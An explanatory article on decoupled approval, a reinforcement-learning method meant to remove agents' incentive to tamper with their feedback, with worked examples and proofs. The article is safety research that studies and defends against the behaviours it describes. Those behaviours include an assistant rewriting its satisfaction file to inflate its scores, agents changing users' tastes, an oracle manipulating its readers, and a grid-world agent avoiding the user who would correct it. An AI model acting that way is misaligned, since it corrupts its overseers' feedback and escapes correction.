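# Decoupled approval as a defense against feedback tampering in deep reinforcement learning

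## What problem is decoupled approval meant to solve?

Decoupled approval is a method for training reinforcement learning agents that can corrupt the feedback they learn from, which ordinary reinforcement learning assumes they cannot do. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one of them, and learns only from a judgement of the other.

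### Reinforcement learning and the secure reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state, which is its current situation, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting those probabilities based on the rewards. The standard mathematical model of this process is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness.

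Most agents learn to maximize the return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after that, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. If γ = 0.9, for example, R₃ is multiplied by 0.81. An agent with γ = 0 maximizes only the next reward and is usually called "myopic".

These definitions come from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* also states that the agent may know a great deal about how its rewards are computed, but the computation must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily" because it defines the task. This assumption is safe in board games, since no legal move in chess, for example, changes the rule for who has won. It is harder to justify when the reward comes from a person the agent talks to, or from a program on a computer the agent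 can use. In *REALab* (2020), which also introduced a simulator for studying the problem, Kumar and colleagues object that the usual formulation takes secure access to feedback for granted, even though an agent that is part of the world it acts on may be able to corrupt whatever produces that feedback.

### An assistant and its satisfaction file

Suppose a company trains a software assistant on user satisfaction. After each task the user enters a score, the score goes into a file, and the training program reads the file. The assistant has permission to edit files on the same machine, including this one. (The example that Uesato and colleagues give is subtler: their assistant learns to change its users, so that they become easier to satisfy. Rewriting a file is a cruder route to the same end and makes the arithmetic easier to follow.)

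Suppose a user asks an assistant for a train ticket. The assistant can book the ticket, which the user would score at 8, or it can instead rewrite the file that records the user's scores, which the user would score at 2. But rewriting the file adds 10 to the score being recorded, so the training program reads 8 for booking and 12 for rewriting.

At first the assistant picks each action half the time, so the average score in the file is 10. Booking scores 2 below that average and rewriting scores 2 above it. Learning rules all make actions that score above average more likely, so the assistant starts rewriting more often. Rewriting still scores higher than booking however often the assistant picks it, so its probability keeps rising until the assistant does little else. The average score in the file climbs from 10 towards 12, while the user's actual satisfaction drops from 5 towards 2.

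The assistant in this example doesn't need to understand what the file is for, or to want anything. It only needs to make the edit once or twice by chance, and the learning rule then reinforces it. Uesato and colleagues separate two conditions for tampering, the capability to tamper and the incentive to do so. A weak agent may never find the edit, but if it is harmless only because it is weak, it can start tampering as it improves. They therefore look for a training method that removes the incentive.

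An agent that values future rewards has a stronger incentive to tamper. Suppose the edit leaves a script running that adds 10 to every later entry too. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the extra points are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100, so tampering could be worthwhile even if it took many otherwise useless steps to prepare. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument. It considers an action that rewires the reward, fixing every future reward at a set value, and proves that, under its assumptions, this beats any course of action without tampering.

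### Tampering and badly chosen rewards

The file example is a case of tampering because the user gave an accurate score and something altered it on the way to the learning algorithm. Anthropic, an AI company, compares tampering to an employee who hacks the payroll system and adds a zero to their own salary.

A badly chosen reward is a separate problem from tampering. In a well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game found that it could get a high score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. Nobody had altered the score. The game awarded points for hitting targets, but its designers had wanted the agent to race. Similarly, if users gave high marks to flattery, the assistant could learn to flatter them even though every number in the file was exactly what a user had typed. Locking the file would not prevent this.

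Researchers use the term "tampering" inconsistently. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process and exclude the gaming of a reward function. Anthropic treats tampering as an especially troubling form of "specification gaming". Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, use "reward corruption" to cover a boat-racing agent that games its reward function, a faulty sensor and a hijacked reward signal. Decoupled approval addresses tampering in the narrow sense, where the feedback that reaches the learning algorithm differs from the feedback the supervisor gave. It takes the supervisor's own judgement as given.

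The assistant that changes its users' tastes is a borderline case, because users sincerely gave the scores it gets. Changing their tastes counts as tampering only if "the feedback the supervisor supplied" means the judgement users would have given before the assistant influenced them. That seems to be the intended reading, since Uesato and colleagues ask for a system that conforms to the user's current preferences and has no incentive to influence them.

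### The corrupt feedback MDP

To say any of this precisely, one needs a model in which feedback can go astray. Kumar and colleagues supplied it in *REALab* under the name of corrupt feedback MDP. It keeps the states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary MDP and adds three things: queries, which are the questions an agent can put to its supervisor; feedback, which is the supervisor's answer; and a corruption function, which may change the answer before it arrives. The supervisor can be a person, a program or another model. In the notation of Uesato and colleagues, one time step goes like this:

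1. The agent is in state Sₜ. The user is waiting for a train ticket.
2. The agent carries out an action Aₜ, the executed action, and submits a query Kₜ. With the kind of feedback used here, the query names an action and asks how good it would be in this state.
3. The supervisor answers with the true feedback, Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ). The function δ stands for the supervisor's judgement. Asked about booking the ticket, it returns 8.
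4. The executed action moves the world into a new state, Sₜ₊₁. If the assistant edited the file, this is a state in which the file has been doctored.
5. The corruption function c turns the true feedback into the observed feedback, D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁). The learning algorithm sees this number and never the true one.

True feedback depends on the old state and the query, while corruption also depends on the new state. The executed action can affect the score only through the new state. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the query is always the executed action, the supervisor's answer is the reward, and the corruption function c returns its input unchanged. The reward function of the underlying MDP remains in the model and describes the user's intended task. The agent's success depends on how much of that reward it collects, regardless of the observed feedback.

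Tampering, in this model, is behavior that makes observed feedback differ from true feedback.

### Approval, and why the agent optimizes it myopically

The feedback in decoupled approval scores how good an action is in a given state, including its long-term consequences, whereas an ordinary reward scores what has just happened. If the supervisor would rather the agent took action a₁ than a₂ in state s, then the approval δ(s, a₁) is greater than δ(s, a₂). For example, suppose the assistant checks the user's calendar before it buys the ticket. The check achieves nothing by itself and might earn a reward of zero, but a sensible supervisor would strongly approve of it because it prevents a wasted purchase.

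Since approval already accounts for an action's future effects, adding up future approval would count the same benefits twice. The agent should instead take whichever action has the highest expected approval now. This is myopic optimization, and in practice it means running a standard algorithm with approval in place of reward and γ set to 0. The supervisor has to provide the foresight. *MONA* (2025), a later paper that combines myopic optimization with approval, describes the approval term as an overseer's estimate of how much an action improved future prospects.

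Earlier work on human trainers had found a practical reason to discount future reward heavily. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found that people tend to give more positive scores than negative ones. If a task ends when the agent reaches the goal, a far-sighted agent can therefore score higher by circling to collect praise than by finishing. They called this the "positive circuits" problem and concluded that such tasks need low discount factors. Knox and Stone (2014) later reported that the problem shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when they converted simple tasks into ones with no end point, and that far-sighted learning from human scores could then succeed. Human feedback therefore does not always require γ = 0. The case for γ = 0 is stronger when the feedback is approval, because it follows from what an approval score means.

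Decoupled approval also depends heavily on the supervisor. Uesato and colleagues' theory assumes that the supervisor knows the environment well enough for the agent to maximize long-run reward by taking the most approved action at every step.

Myopia removes part of the incentive to tamper. The script worth 100 points to a far-sighted assistant is worth only 10 to a myopic one, which has no reason to spend several steps setting it up. But the myopic assistant still gets those 10 points on the step where it makes the edit, and 12 points is still more than 8.

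### Why corruption needs some limit

No method can cope with every possible corruption of the reward, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in 2017. Their theorem is about regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy for its environment. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent must be ready for every combination of reward function and corruption function, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

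The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes it back to r before the agent sees it. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. If it earns a true total of G over ten steps in one world, it earns 10 − G in the other. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) illustrates the same idea with two buttons and a scorekeeper. If the reports suddenly flip, either the buttons have swapped payouts or the scorekeeper has started to lie, and the reports in every later round would be identical in either case.

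Suppose the best possible total in the first world is 8 and the worst is 1, so the best possible total in the mirror world is 9. The agent's regret is 8 − G in the first world and 9 − (10 − G), or G − 1, in the second. These add up to 7 whatever G is, so the agent's regret is at least 3.5 in one of the two worlds. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this problem with a house robot that gets maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because the water has shorted its sensor. The robot might suspect the shower reward and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

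Everitt and colleagues summarize the result as showing that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption. This is looser than the theorem, which bounds the worst case to within a factor of two, but the practical implication is much the same. They also note that the result applies to agents that receive feedback about states they are not in, so asking about something other than what the agent is doing is not enough by itself. Without further assumptions, such an agent cannot tell a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

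### Query-independent corruption

The 2017 paper avoids the conclusion of its own theorem by limiting where corruption can occur, for instance by assuming that some states are known to be safe. Uesato and colleagues instead limit the form corruption can take. They assume that it adds an offset to the true feedback, and that this offset can vary with the state but not with the query: c(s, k, d) = d + cₛ, where d is the true feedback, k is the query, and cₛ is the offset for state s. They call this "additive query-independent" corruption, or query-independent corruption for short.

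The simplest example is a button that adds 10 to every score. Once the agent has pressed it, a query about booking the ticket returns 18 instead of 8, and a query about pressing the button returns 12 instead of 2. Both scores are wrong, but booking still scores 6 points higher. The rewritten satisfaction file also fits the definition if the edit adds the same 10 points whichever action the supervisor was asked about. An edit that replaced every entry with 10 would not fit, because it would erase the difference. Adding 10 points would not fit either if entries were capped at 10, because the 8 would gain 2 points and the 2 would gain 8.

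Ordinary training on approval fails even under this mild corruption. In such training, which can be called coupled approval, the supervisor always judges the executed action. Uesato and colleagues show that a myopic agent then learns to maximize δ(s, a) plus the expected offset in the state that action a leads to. It learns to prefer the wrong action whenever the offset, multiplied by the extra probability of reaching the corrupted state, exceeds the gap in true approval. For the assistant the gap is 6, so the offset of 10 is enough if the button always works. If the button works only half the time, the offset would have to exceed 12, and the assistant would go back to booking tickets. But the definition does not cap the offset, so wherever an inferior action leads to different states than the best one does, some offset is large enough to make an agent trained this way prefer the inferior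 action.

In coupled training, on the step when the agent presses the button, the supervisor scores only that action, so only that action receives the extra points. The points would be harmless if every action received them equally.

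## How does the training scheme work, and where did it come from?

In coupled approval, the agent takes an action and receives a score for that same action. Uesato and colleagues use two actions instead, one for the agent to take and one to be scored. Their main algorithm, decoupled approval policy gradients (DA-PG), does this with a small change to the policy gradient, a standard training method.

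### One step of training

In a policy-gradient method, the policy is a formula, usually a neural network, with a list of adjustable numbers called parameters. The symbol θ stands for the whole list, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. DA-PG starts with every parameter at zero and then repeats five steps:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an executed action a from the policy, then draw a query action k from the same policy, ignoring what a turned out to be.
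3. Carry out a, which moves the world to a new state s′.
4. Receive the observed approval of the query, d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)). The supervisor judged k, but a may have corrupted the score.
5. Change the parameters from θ to θ + α d̃ ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s).

In the last step, α is a small number that scales the change to the parameters. The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s) gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises the logarithm of k's probability fastest. A high score moves the parameters far in that direction, and a negative score moves them the opposite way. The logarithm corrects for how often the agent asks about each action. Its gradient equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so an action the agent asks about often gets a smaller update each time.

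The executed action does not appear in the update. Its probability can still change, but only because probabilities must add up to 1 and because the neural network shares parameters across actions.

The assistant can book a train ticket (true approval 8) or rewrite its satisfaction file (true approval 2), which adds 10 points to whatever score goes into the file. It has one parameter, θ, and books with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). When θ = 0, this probability is 50%, and the gradient is 0.5 for a query about booking and −0.5 for a query about rewriting. In this example, α is 0.1.

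Suppose the assistant rewrites the file while asking about booking. The user's 8 becomes 18, so θ rises by 0.1 × 18 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the probability of booking goes up to 71%. The extra 10 points make booking more likely, even though rewriting produced them. If the assistant had asked about rewriting instead, the observed score would have been 12, θ would have fallen by 0.6, and the probability of booking would have dropped to 35%. The two cases are equally likely, and the extra points add 0.5 to θ in one and subtract 0.5 in the other, so on average they have no effect. Uesato and colleagues prove that the same holds for any policy when corruption is query-independent.

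If step 2 sets k equal to a instead of drawing it separately, DA-PG becomes coupled approval. At θ = 0, booking then raises θ by 0.4 and rewriting lowers it by 0.6, so the assistant drifts towards rewriting the file.

The two draws often match by chance. They match half the time at the start, and on about 90% of steps once the policy picks one action 95% of the time. On those steps, a decoupled agent sees exactly what a coupled agent would see. Decoupling protects against tampering because the draws are independent, so the fact that the agent has just tampered gives no information about which action the supervisor was judging.

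### Scoring every action before it happens

Uesato and colleagues explain decoupled approval by comparing it with a scheme they regard as impractical. In this scheme, the agent sends its supervisor a text description of a proposed action at each step, and the supervisor scores the proposal before the agent acts. The agent learns from these scores, and its designers can also have it do nothing if the score is too low.

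Under this scheme, a proposal to rewrite the satisfaction file gets its score of 2 while the file is still intact, so carrying out the edit can't improve that score. An edit from an earlier step could still be inflating scores, but adding the same amount to every score doesn't favor any proposal. In ordinary training on approval, as Rohin Shah points out in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the work, the feedback arrives after the agent has acted, when the file may already record the user as fully satisfied.

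The obvious drawback of asking for approval before acting is the delay. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. They put the usual delay in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, long enough for the robot to make between 6 and 24 decisions. Requiring a supervisor to approve each decision in advance would make the robot much slower, even if the supervisor never stopped to think.

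With decoupled approval, the agent acts without waiting for the supervisor, who can judge the query later. Suppose the user scores a day's queries in the evening, and by then the assistant has edited the file. The edit may inflate all of their scores, but the assistant drew each query independently of the action it carried out at that step. Queries about rewriting the file are therefore no more likely than other queries to coincide with an actual edit, so the inflated scores don't reinforce tampering.

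Unlike the slow scheme, however, decoupled approval doesn't let the supervisor stop an edit to the file. The assistant may make the edit before anyone has judged it, and training only keeps the assistant from becoming more likely to make it again.

Neither scheme requires the supervisor to recognize tampering. Shah explains that the supervisor only has to notice that rewriting the file does not help with being a good assistant, and need not foresee that it would corrupt the feedback. Uesato and colleagues call a supervisor "tampering-agnostic" if they neither reward nor penalize tampering as such.

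### Learning from human approval

Approval scores come from earlier work on training agents by hand. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people watch a program play Tetris and reward or punish its moves. The program learned to predict the trainer's score for each possible move and always chose the move with the highest prediction. It did not consider the scores that future moves might earn, and relied on the trainer to judge each move's long-term effects. By its third game it was clearing about 66 lines, compared with 5 for the best of the self-taught programs in the study. Two of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games.

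TAMER thus separates looking ahead from learning, but the trainer still judges the move the agent has made. In the Tetris program, a score takes effect two turns after the agent chose the move, so the agent can repeat a bad move once before the first punishment counts. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes the trainer's signal as a direct label on recent behavior. If that behavior corrupted the signal, the corrupted label would apply to the same behavior.

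Uesato and colleagues also cite COACH, a name shared by two methods. In the 2015 method they cite, trainers correct the agent by telling it to increase or decrease the size of its current action. The COACH that MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017 is closer to DA-PG, because its trainers score actions and the scores feed directly into a policy-gradient update.

MacGlashan and colleagues built their method on the finding that people judge an action against what they have come to expect. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog by scoring each of its steps from −50 to 50. All the workers eventually saw the same mediocre step. Those who had watched the dog behave badly gave it 9.8 on average, while those who had watched it perform at the same mediocre level gave it −18.3. Such scores resemble the advantage, a reinforcement learning term for how much better an action is than the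 agent's average behavior in that state.

Scoring relative to an average subtracts the same amount from every action in a state. MacGlashan and colleagues note that such a shift does not bias the policy-gradient update, provided that it doesn't depend on the action being scored. DA-PG relies on the same property. It draws the query separately from the action taken, so corruption that doesn't depend on the query becomes a shift of this kind.

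The update rules are also almost identical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep learning, multiplies the trainer's feedback (−1, 0 or 1) by ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s), where a is the action the agent took. Replacing a with an independently drawn query, and the feedback with observed approval, gives DA-PG.

### Judging something other than what the agent is doing

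The idea of approving an action without the agent carrying it out comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed "approval-directed" agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In one version, the agent learns to make these estimates from examples, and the overseer can rate any action at any time, whether or not the agent took it.

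In a more concrete version from 2016, the agent carries out most of its actions without review. Occasionally it sends a description of an action to a person instead, and training uses only the reviewed actions. Beyond addressing tampering, Christiano wanted an alternative to building machines that pursue goals, since a machine with slightly wrong goals could work against its users. Uesato and colleagues present decoupled approval as a form of approval direction with a particular rule for choosing queries.

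In a 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues introduced the term "decoupled reinforcement learning" for a different separation, between the state the agent is in and the state it learns about. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the reward it observes there is falsely high, it has no other evidence to correct it. In the decoupled version, an agent in state s receives a reward report about a randomly chosen state s′, though some reports may be blank.

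Such reports allow cross-checking. For example, a robot might know that at most one of two rooms corrupts its rewards, which are always 0 or 1. It observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the bathroom. Both observations could be right, the bathroom could be corrupt and both true rewards 0, or the kitchen could be corrupt and both true rewards 1. If the robot can ask about both rooms' rewards from each room, and gets the same pair of answers in both places, the answers must be true, because false answers would require both rooms to be corrupt.

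Everitt and colleagues extend this into a theorem. Suppose at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can learn about every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. Then the average regret per step shrinks to zero for an agent that weighs the evidence correctly. If at most one state is corrupt, learning about each state from three different states is always enough, because at least two of the three give correct information.

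In decoupled approval, the agent asks only about the current state and varies the action it asks about, so it cannot hold such a vote and never finds out which scores were corrupt. But the method does not require safe states or a limit on how many states are corrupt. The supervisor also judges situations that the agent encounters, which Uesato and colleagues expect to make learning more efficient than asking about random states.

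### Answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) studied a related problem with oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for correct predictions that people read can get more reward by manipulating its readers. The paper's "counterfactual oracle" separates the answers people read from the answers used for training.

With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to the answer's accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read its answer only after that. Since the oracle can earn reward only for hidden answers, its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the prediction.

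Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with an oracle, a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was published, the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 without a published prediction therefore makes 7.8 if the oracle publishes a prediction of 6. An oracle trained on published answers would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing that prediction would make the company's profit 10.5 (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5).

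The counterfactual oracle learned to predict what profits would be if its predictions stayed hidden. Its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, because publishing the predictions still changed the profits.

When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced drafts of their work on the forum LessWrong, they called decoupled approval closely related to both approval direction and counterfactual oracles. The parallel with oracles is limited because a supervisor has to read a query to judge it, whereas no person reads an oracle's hidden answers. The wording of a query could therefore influence the supervisor even if the agent never carries out the action the query describes. Decoupled approval does not prevent this influence, and the assumption that corruption is independent of the query excludes it from consideration.

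### Judging plans inside a model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later version of the oracle in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. Current-reward-function optimization, another ancestor of decoupled approval, also relies on planning inside a model. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, trace this approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function.

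An agent of this kind simulates the future that a plan would lead to and scores it with its current reward function. If the assistant considers replacing that function with one that always returns the maximum, the current function gives the plan a low score, because the simulated future contains a modified program and no train ticket. The method separates the function that evaluates a plan from the function that will be in place after the agent carries it out.

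This can give the agent a reason to resist correction. In a grid world example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function favors rocks until it passes the user, who corrects the error. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later behavior avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if it would always follow its current reward function has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. Decoupled approval avoids this problem because a myopic agent gains nothing by protecting later scores.

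The more practical obstacle is that the method needs a model of the environment. As Uesato and colleagues describe it, the agent uses past data to learn how the world responds to actions and how rewards depend on the results, then improves its policy entirely within a simulation built from what it learned. Simulated actions can't alter the real reward process. But as Shah's summary notes, many deep reinforcement learning agents learn by acting in the real environment, without such a simulation. In the satisfaction file example, current-reward-function optimization would mean asking the user whether the edit is a good idea before making it. The assistant can't ask about every action, though, and it has to try some actions in order to learn.

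### The contribution of the 2020 paper

Uesato and colleagues filled that gap by drawing queries from the same policy the agent uses to act, though the two draws may differ in how much they explore. This rule suits the policy gradient, whose update assumes that the scored actions come from the current policy. Queries from any other source would need reweighting. To adapt a deep learning agent that already trains myopically on approval, a programmer only has to sample a second action, send it to the supervisor and train on the resulting score. The paper also introduces DA-QL, which applies the idea to Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action and derives the policy from those values.

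The analysis was also new. Most earlier work on tampering assumed that an agent maximizes some known function and asked how it would behave. Uesato and colleagues object that it can be hard to tell from a learning algorithm's code what it maximizes, if anything. For example, DA-QL learns from the same feedback with or without one correction term, but settles on a different policy in each case. The researchers therefore study the learning process itself, looking at the direction of the average policy update and the policy that learning eventually reaches. They prove results about both for query-independent corruption and test the algorithms in the REALab simulator, in what they believe were the first experiments on tampering incentives in agents with neural-network policies.

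## Why does corrupted feedback cancel out of the learning update?

In the satisfaction-file example, the 10 extra points cancel out on average when the assistant is equally likely to book and to rewrite. They also cancel out on average with any other probabilities and any number of actions. The proof takes three lines of algebra, and similar algebra shows what goes wrong in coupled approval.

### What a coupled agent maximizes

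In coupled approval, the observed score is δ(s, a) + cₛ′, where a is the executed action, s′ is the state it leads to, and cₛ′ is the offset in that state. The same action can lead to different states by chance, so let C(s, a) be the average offset after action a in state s. Write E[…] for an average over everything random in the step, Σₐ for a sum over all actions, and π for the policy π_θ. The average policy-gradient update is then α times

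E[(δ(s, a) + cₛ′) ∇ log π(a | s)] = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) [δ(s, a) + C(s, a)].

The two sides are equal because π times ∇ log π is ∇π. The sum on the right is the policy's average true approval plus its average corruption, so the update increases this total. As Uesato and colleagues point out, the learning algorithm works correctly but maximizes the wrong quantity.

The smallest example has two actions. The good action has a true approval of 1 and leads to a state with no corruption. The corrupting action has a true approval of 0 and leads to a state that adds 10 to the next score the agent reads, regardless of which action the agent asked about. A coupled agent therefore reads 1 after the good action and 10 after the corrupting one, so the score it maximizes favors the corrupting action by 9 points even though true approval favors the good action by 1.

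### The proof for decoupled approval

The central result about DA-PG is Proposition 7 in the 2020 paper. In any state and for any policy, DA-PG's average update under query-independent corruption equals that of an ordinary policy-gradient agent that receives true approval. The average is over the executed action, the query and the next state, with the policy held fixed. The proof has three steps.

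1. **Split the score.** The observed score is δ(s, k) + cₛ′, so the average update is α times E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[cₛ′ ∇ log π(k | s)]. The first term is the update from true approval. The proof is complete if the second term is zero.
2. **Separate the offset from the query.** The offset cₛ′ depends on the next state, which depends on the executed action a and on chance. The gradient depends on the query k. Since the agent draws a and k independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages: E[cₛ′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].
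3. **Average the gradient.** The gradient of log π(k | s) is ∇π(k | s) divided by π(k | s), and the agent asks about k with probability π(k | s). The two factors of π(k | s) cancel, which leaves Σₖ ∇π(k | s), or ∇ Σₖ π(k | s). Probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

Statisticians call ∇ log π(k | s) the score function, a term unrelated to approval scores. Its average is zero because a policy can only make one action more likely by making others less likely. If every query earned the same approval score, the updates would therefore average to zero.

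Step 1 requires the corruption to be additive. Step 2 requires a and k to be drawn independently and the offset to be the same for every query. In coupled approval, a and k are the same action, so the offset and the gradient vary together and the average of their product need not be zero.

The size of the offset doesn't matter, because any finite number multiplied by zero is zero. The agent could draw the executed action from a different policy, as long as the draw is independent of the query. But step 3 holds only if the query comes from the policy being trained.

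### The four cases in the two-action problem

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each action, called a logit, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their logits. This is a softmax policy. If p is the probability of the corrupting action, the gradient for that action's logit is 1 − p when the query is about the corrupting action and −p when the query is about the good one. At even odds these are 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying by the observed score gives the push on the corrupting action's logit, before the learning rate α scales it:

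| Executed action | Query action | Observed score | Push on the corrupting action's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | −0.5 |
| Good | Corrupting | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupting | Good | 11 | −5.5 |
| Corrupting | Corrupting | 10 | +5 |

A decoupled agent encounters all four cases equally often, so its average push is −0.25. Without corruption, the scores would be 1 and 0 and the pushes would be −0.5 and 0, which also average −0.25. A coupled agent encounters only the cases in the first and last rows, where the average push is +2.25, so it learns to tamper.

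For any p, the average push is −p(1 − p) for a decoupled agent and +9p(1 − p) for a coupled one, so the signs don't depend on p.

### The price is noise

The average update is correct, but almost no single update is close to it. Updates range from −5.5 to +5 around an average of −0.25. Uesato and colleagues don't give a variance for this example, but calculating it from the table gives about 13.8, which is 221 times the variance without corruption (0.0625). A single uncorrupted update has a standard deviation of 0.25, the same size as the average update. To estimate the average that precisely, a decoupled agent would have to average 221 corrupted updates at a fixed policy.

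Larger offsets greatly increase the variance. If the corrupting action added 100 points, the average push would still be −0.25, but the variance would be about 1,263.

The standard way to reduce the variance is to subtract a baseline from each score, usually an estimate of the average score in that state. This leaves the average update unchanged, by step 3 of the proof. The average observed score in the table is 5.5, and subtracting it cuts the variance to 6.25.

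The agent can use a better baseline because the offset depends on the executed action, which the agent knows. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2018) shows that when a policy makes several independent choices at once, such as how to set each joint of a robot, the baseline for one choice can depend on all the others without biasing the update. The executed action and the query are two such choices, so a DA-PG baseline can likewise depend on the executed action.

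In the two-action problem, the average score is 0.5 after the good action and 10.5 after the corrupting one. Using these averages as baselines makes all four pushes −0.25, which removes the variance. With more actions or uneven odds, some variance would remain, but the part caused by the offset would still disappear. In practice the agent would have to learn the baselines from experience, and they would be wrong at first. A coupled agent can't use these baselines because its executed action is also the action being judged, and a baseline that depends on the judged action can bias the update.

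### When a correct average is not enough

Noise can also change what the agent ultimately learns. Each update alters the policy, which determines what the agent samples next, so an unlucky start can reinforce itself.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Beyond variance reduction* with two actions whose rewards were always 1 and 0. They set the baseline to −1. Subtracting −1 adds a point to every score, which is the simplest case of query-independent corruption. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger updates for less likely actions. At three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs ended up on the worse action after 200 steps.

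The extra point did this without changing the average update. When every score is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just sampled, good or bad, which Chung and colleagues call "committal" behavior. Lowering every score makes the agent less likely to repeat what it has just sampled, which can slow learning but makes it harder to get stuck. An action that inflates all scores is therefore more dangerous than one that deflates them, even though Proposition 7 covers both.

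DA-PG uses the ordinary policy gradient, and Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for that method in their two-action problem. Ordinary policy-gradient updates shrink as the policy approaches certainty, so the policy commits to an action more slowly than it would under a natural-gradient method. Combining decoupled approval with a natural-gradient method could remove this protection.

### What the theory guarantees for DA-PG

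Uesato and colleagues distinguish two desirable properties of a learning algorithm. An algorithm has aligned update incentives if its average update never lowers expected approval in any state. It has aligned convergence incentives if its policy eventually converges to one that maximizes approval. An algorithm could have the first property and still stall before reaching the best policy.

They prove the update property for a simple family of policies (Corollary 8). Take two fixed policies, π₁ and π₂, and let the agent learn only how to mix them. It follows π₁ with probability σ(z) and π₂ otherwise, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and z is the single number that training adjusts. By Proposition 7, the average update to z is α times

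σ′(z) × (expected approval of π₁ − expected approval of π₂).

The slope σ′(z) is always positive, so z moves towards whichever policy has the higher true approval. If π₁ always takes the good action and π₂ always takes the corrupting one, the average update is +0.25α when both policies are equally likely. For a coupled agent, the corrupting policy appears to be 9 points better, so the update is −2.25α.

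With only one parameter, a step in the right direction always helps, however large it is. A neural network has many parameters, and a step in the right direction can go too far and make performance worse. Proposition 7 still gives the direction of the average update, but Corollary 8 doesn't extend to the result of taking a step of any size.

DA-PG's gradient shrinks to zero under the conditions of a standard theorem by Richard Sutton and colleagues. That alone doesn't rule out tampering, because the average push −p(1 − p) is zero at p = 1 as well as at p = 0, so an agent that always tampered would have no gradient to follow. To guarantee convergence to the best policy, Uesato and colleagues also assume that expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, meaning that it has no misleading peaks or plateaus. They note that practical problems rarely satisfy this assumption.

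Later work suggests that simple policies do better than this. *Small steps no more* (2025) considers problems with a single state, where each action has a fixed average reward and no two averages are equal. It proves that an agent with a softmax policy, trained by the ordinary policy gradient, converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, even though the problem isn't concave. Earlier proofs required small or shrinking learning rates.

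This theorem doesn't quite cover DA-PG, because tampering shifts the average rewards. In the two-action problem, a query about the good action averages 1 point if the agent never tampers and 11 if it always does. But the good action's lead stays at 1 point however often the agent tampers, and expected progress in the two-action proof depends only on that lead. The argument probably carries over to DA-PG with bounded offsets, though someone would have to check the details. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the original theorem, under additional assumptions, to policies whose actions share parameters linearly, but not to neural networks.

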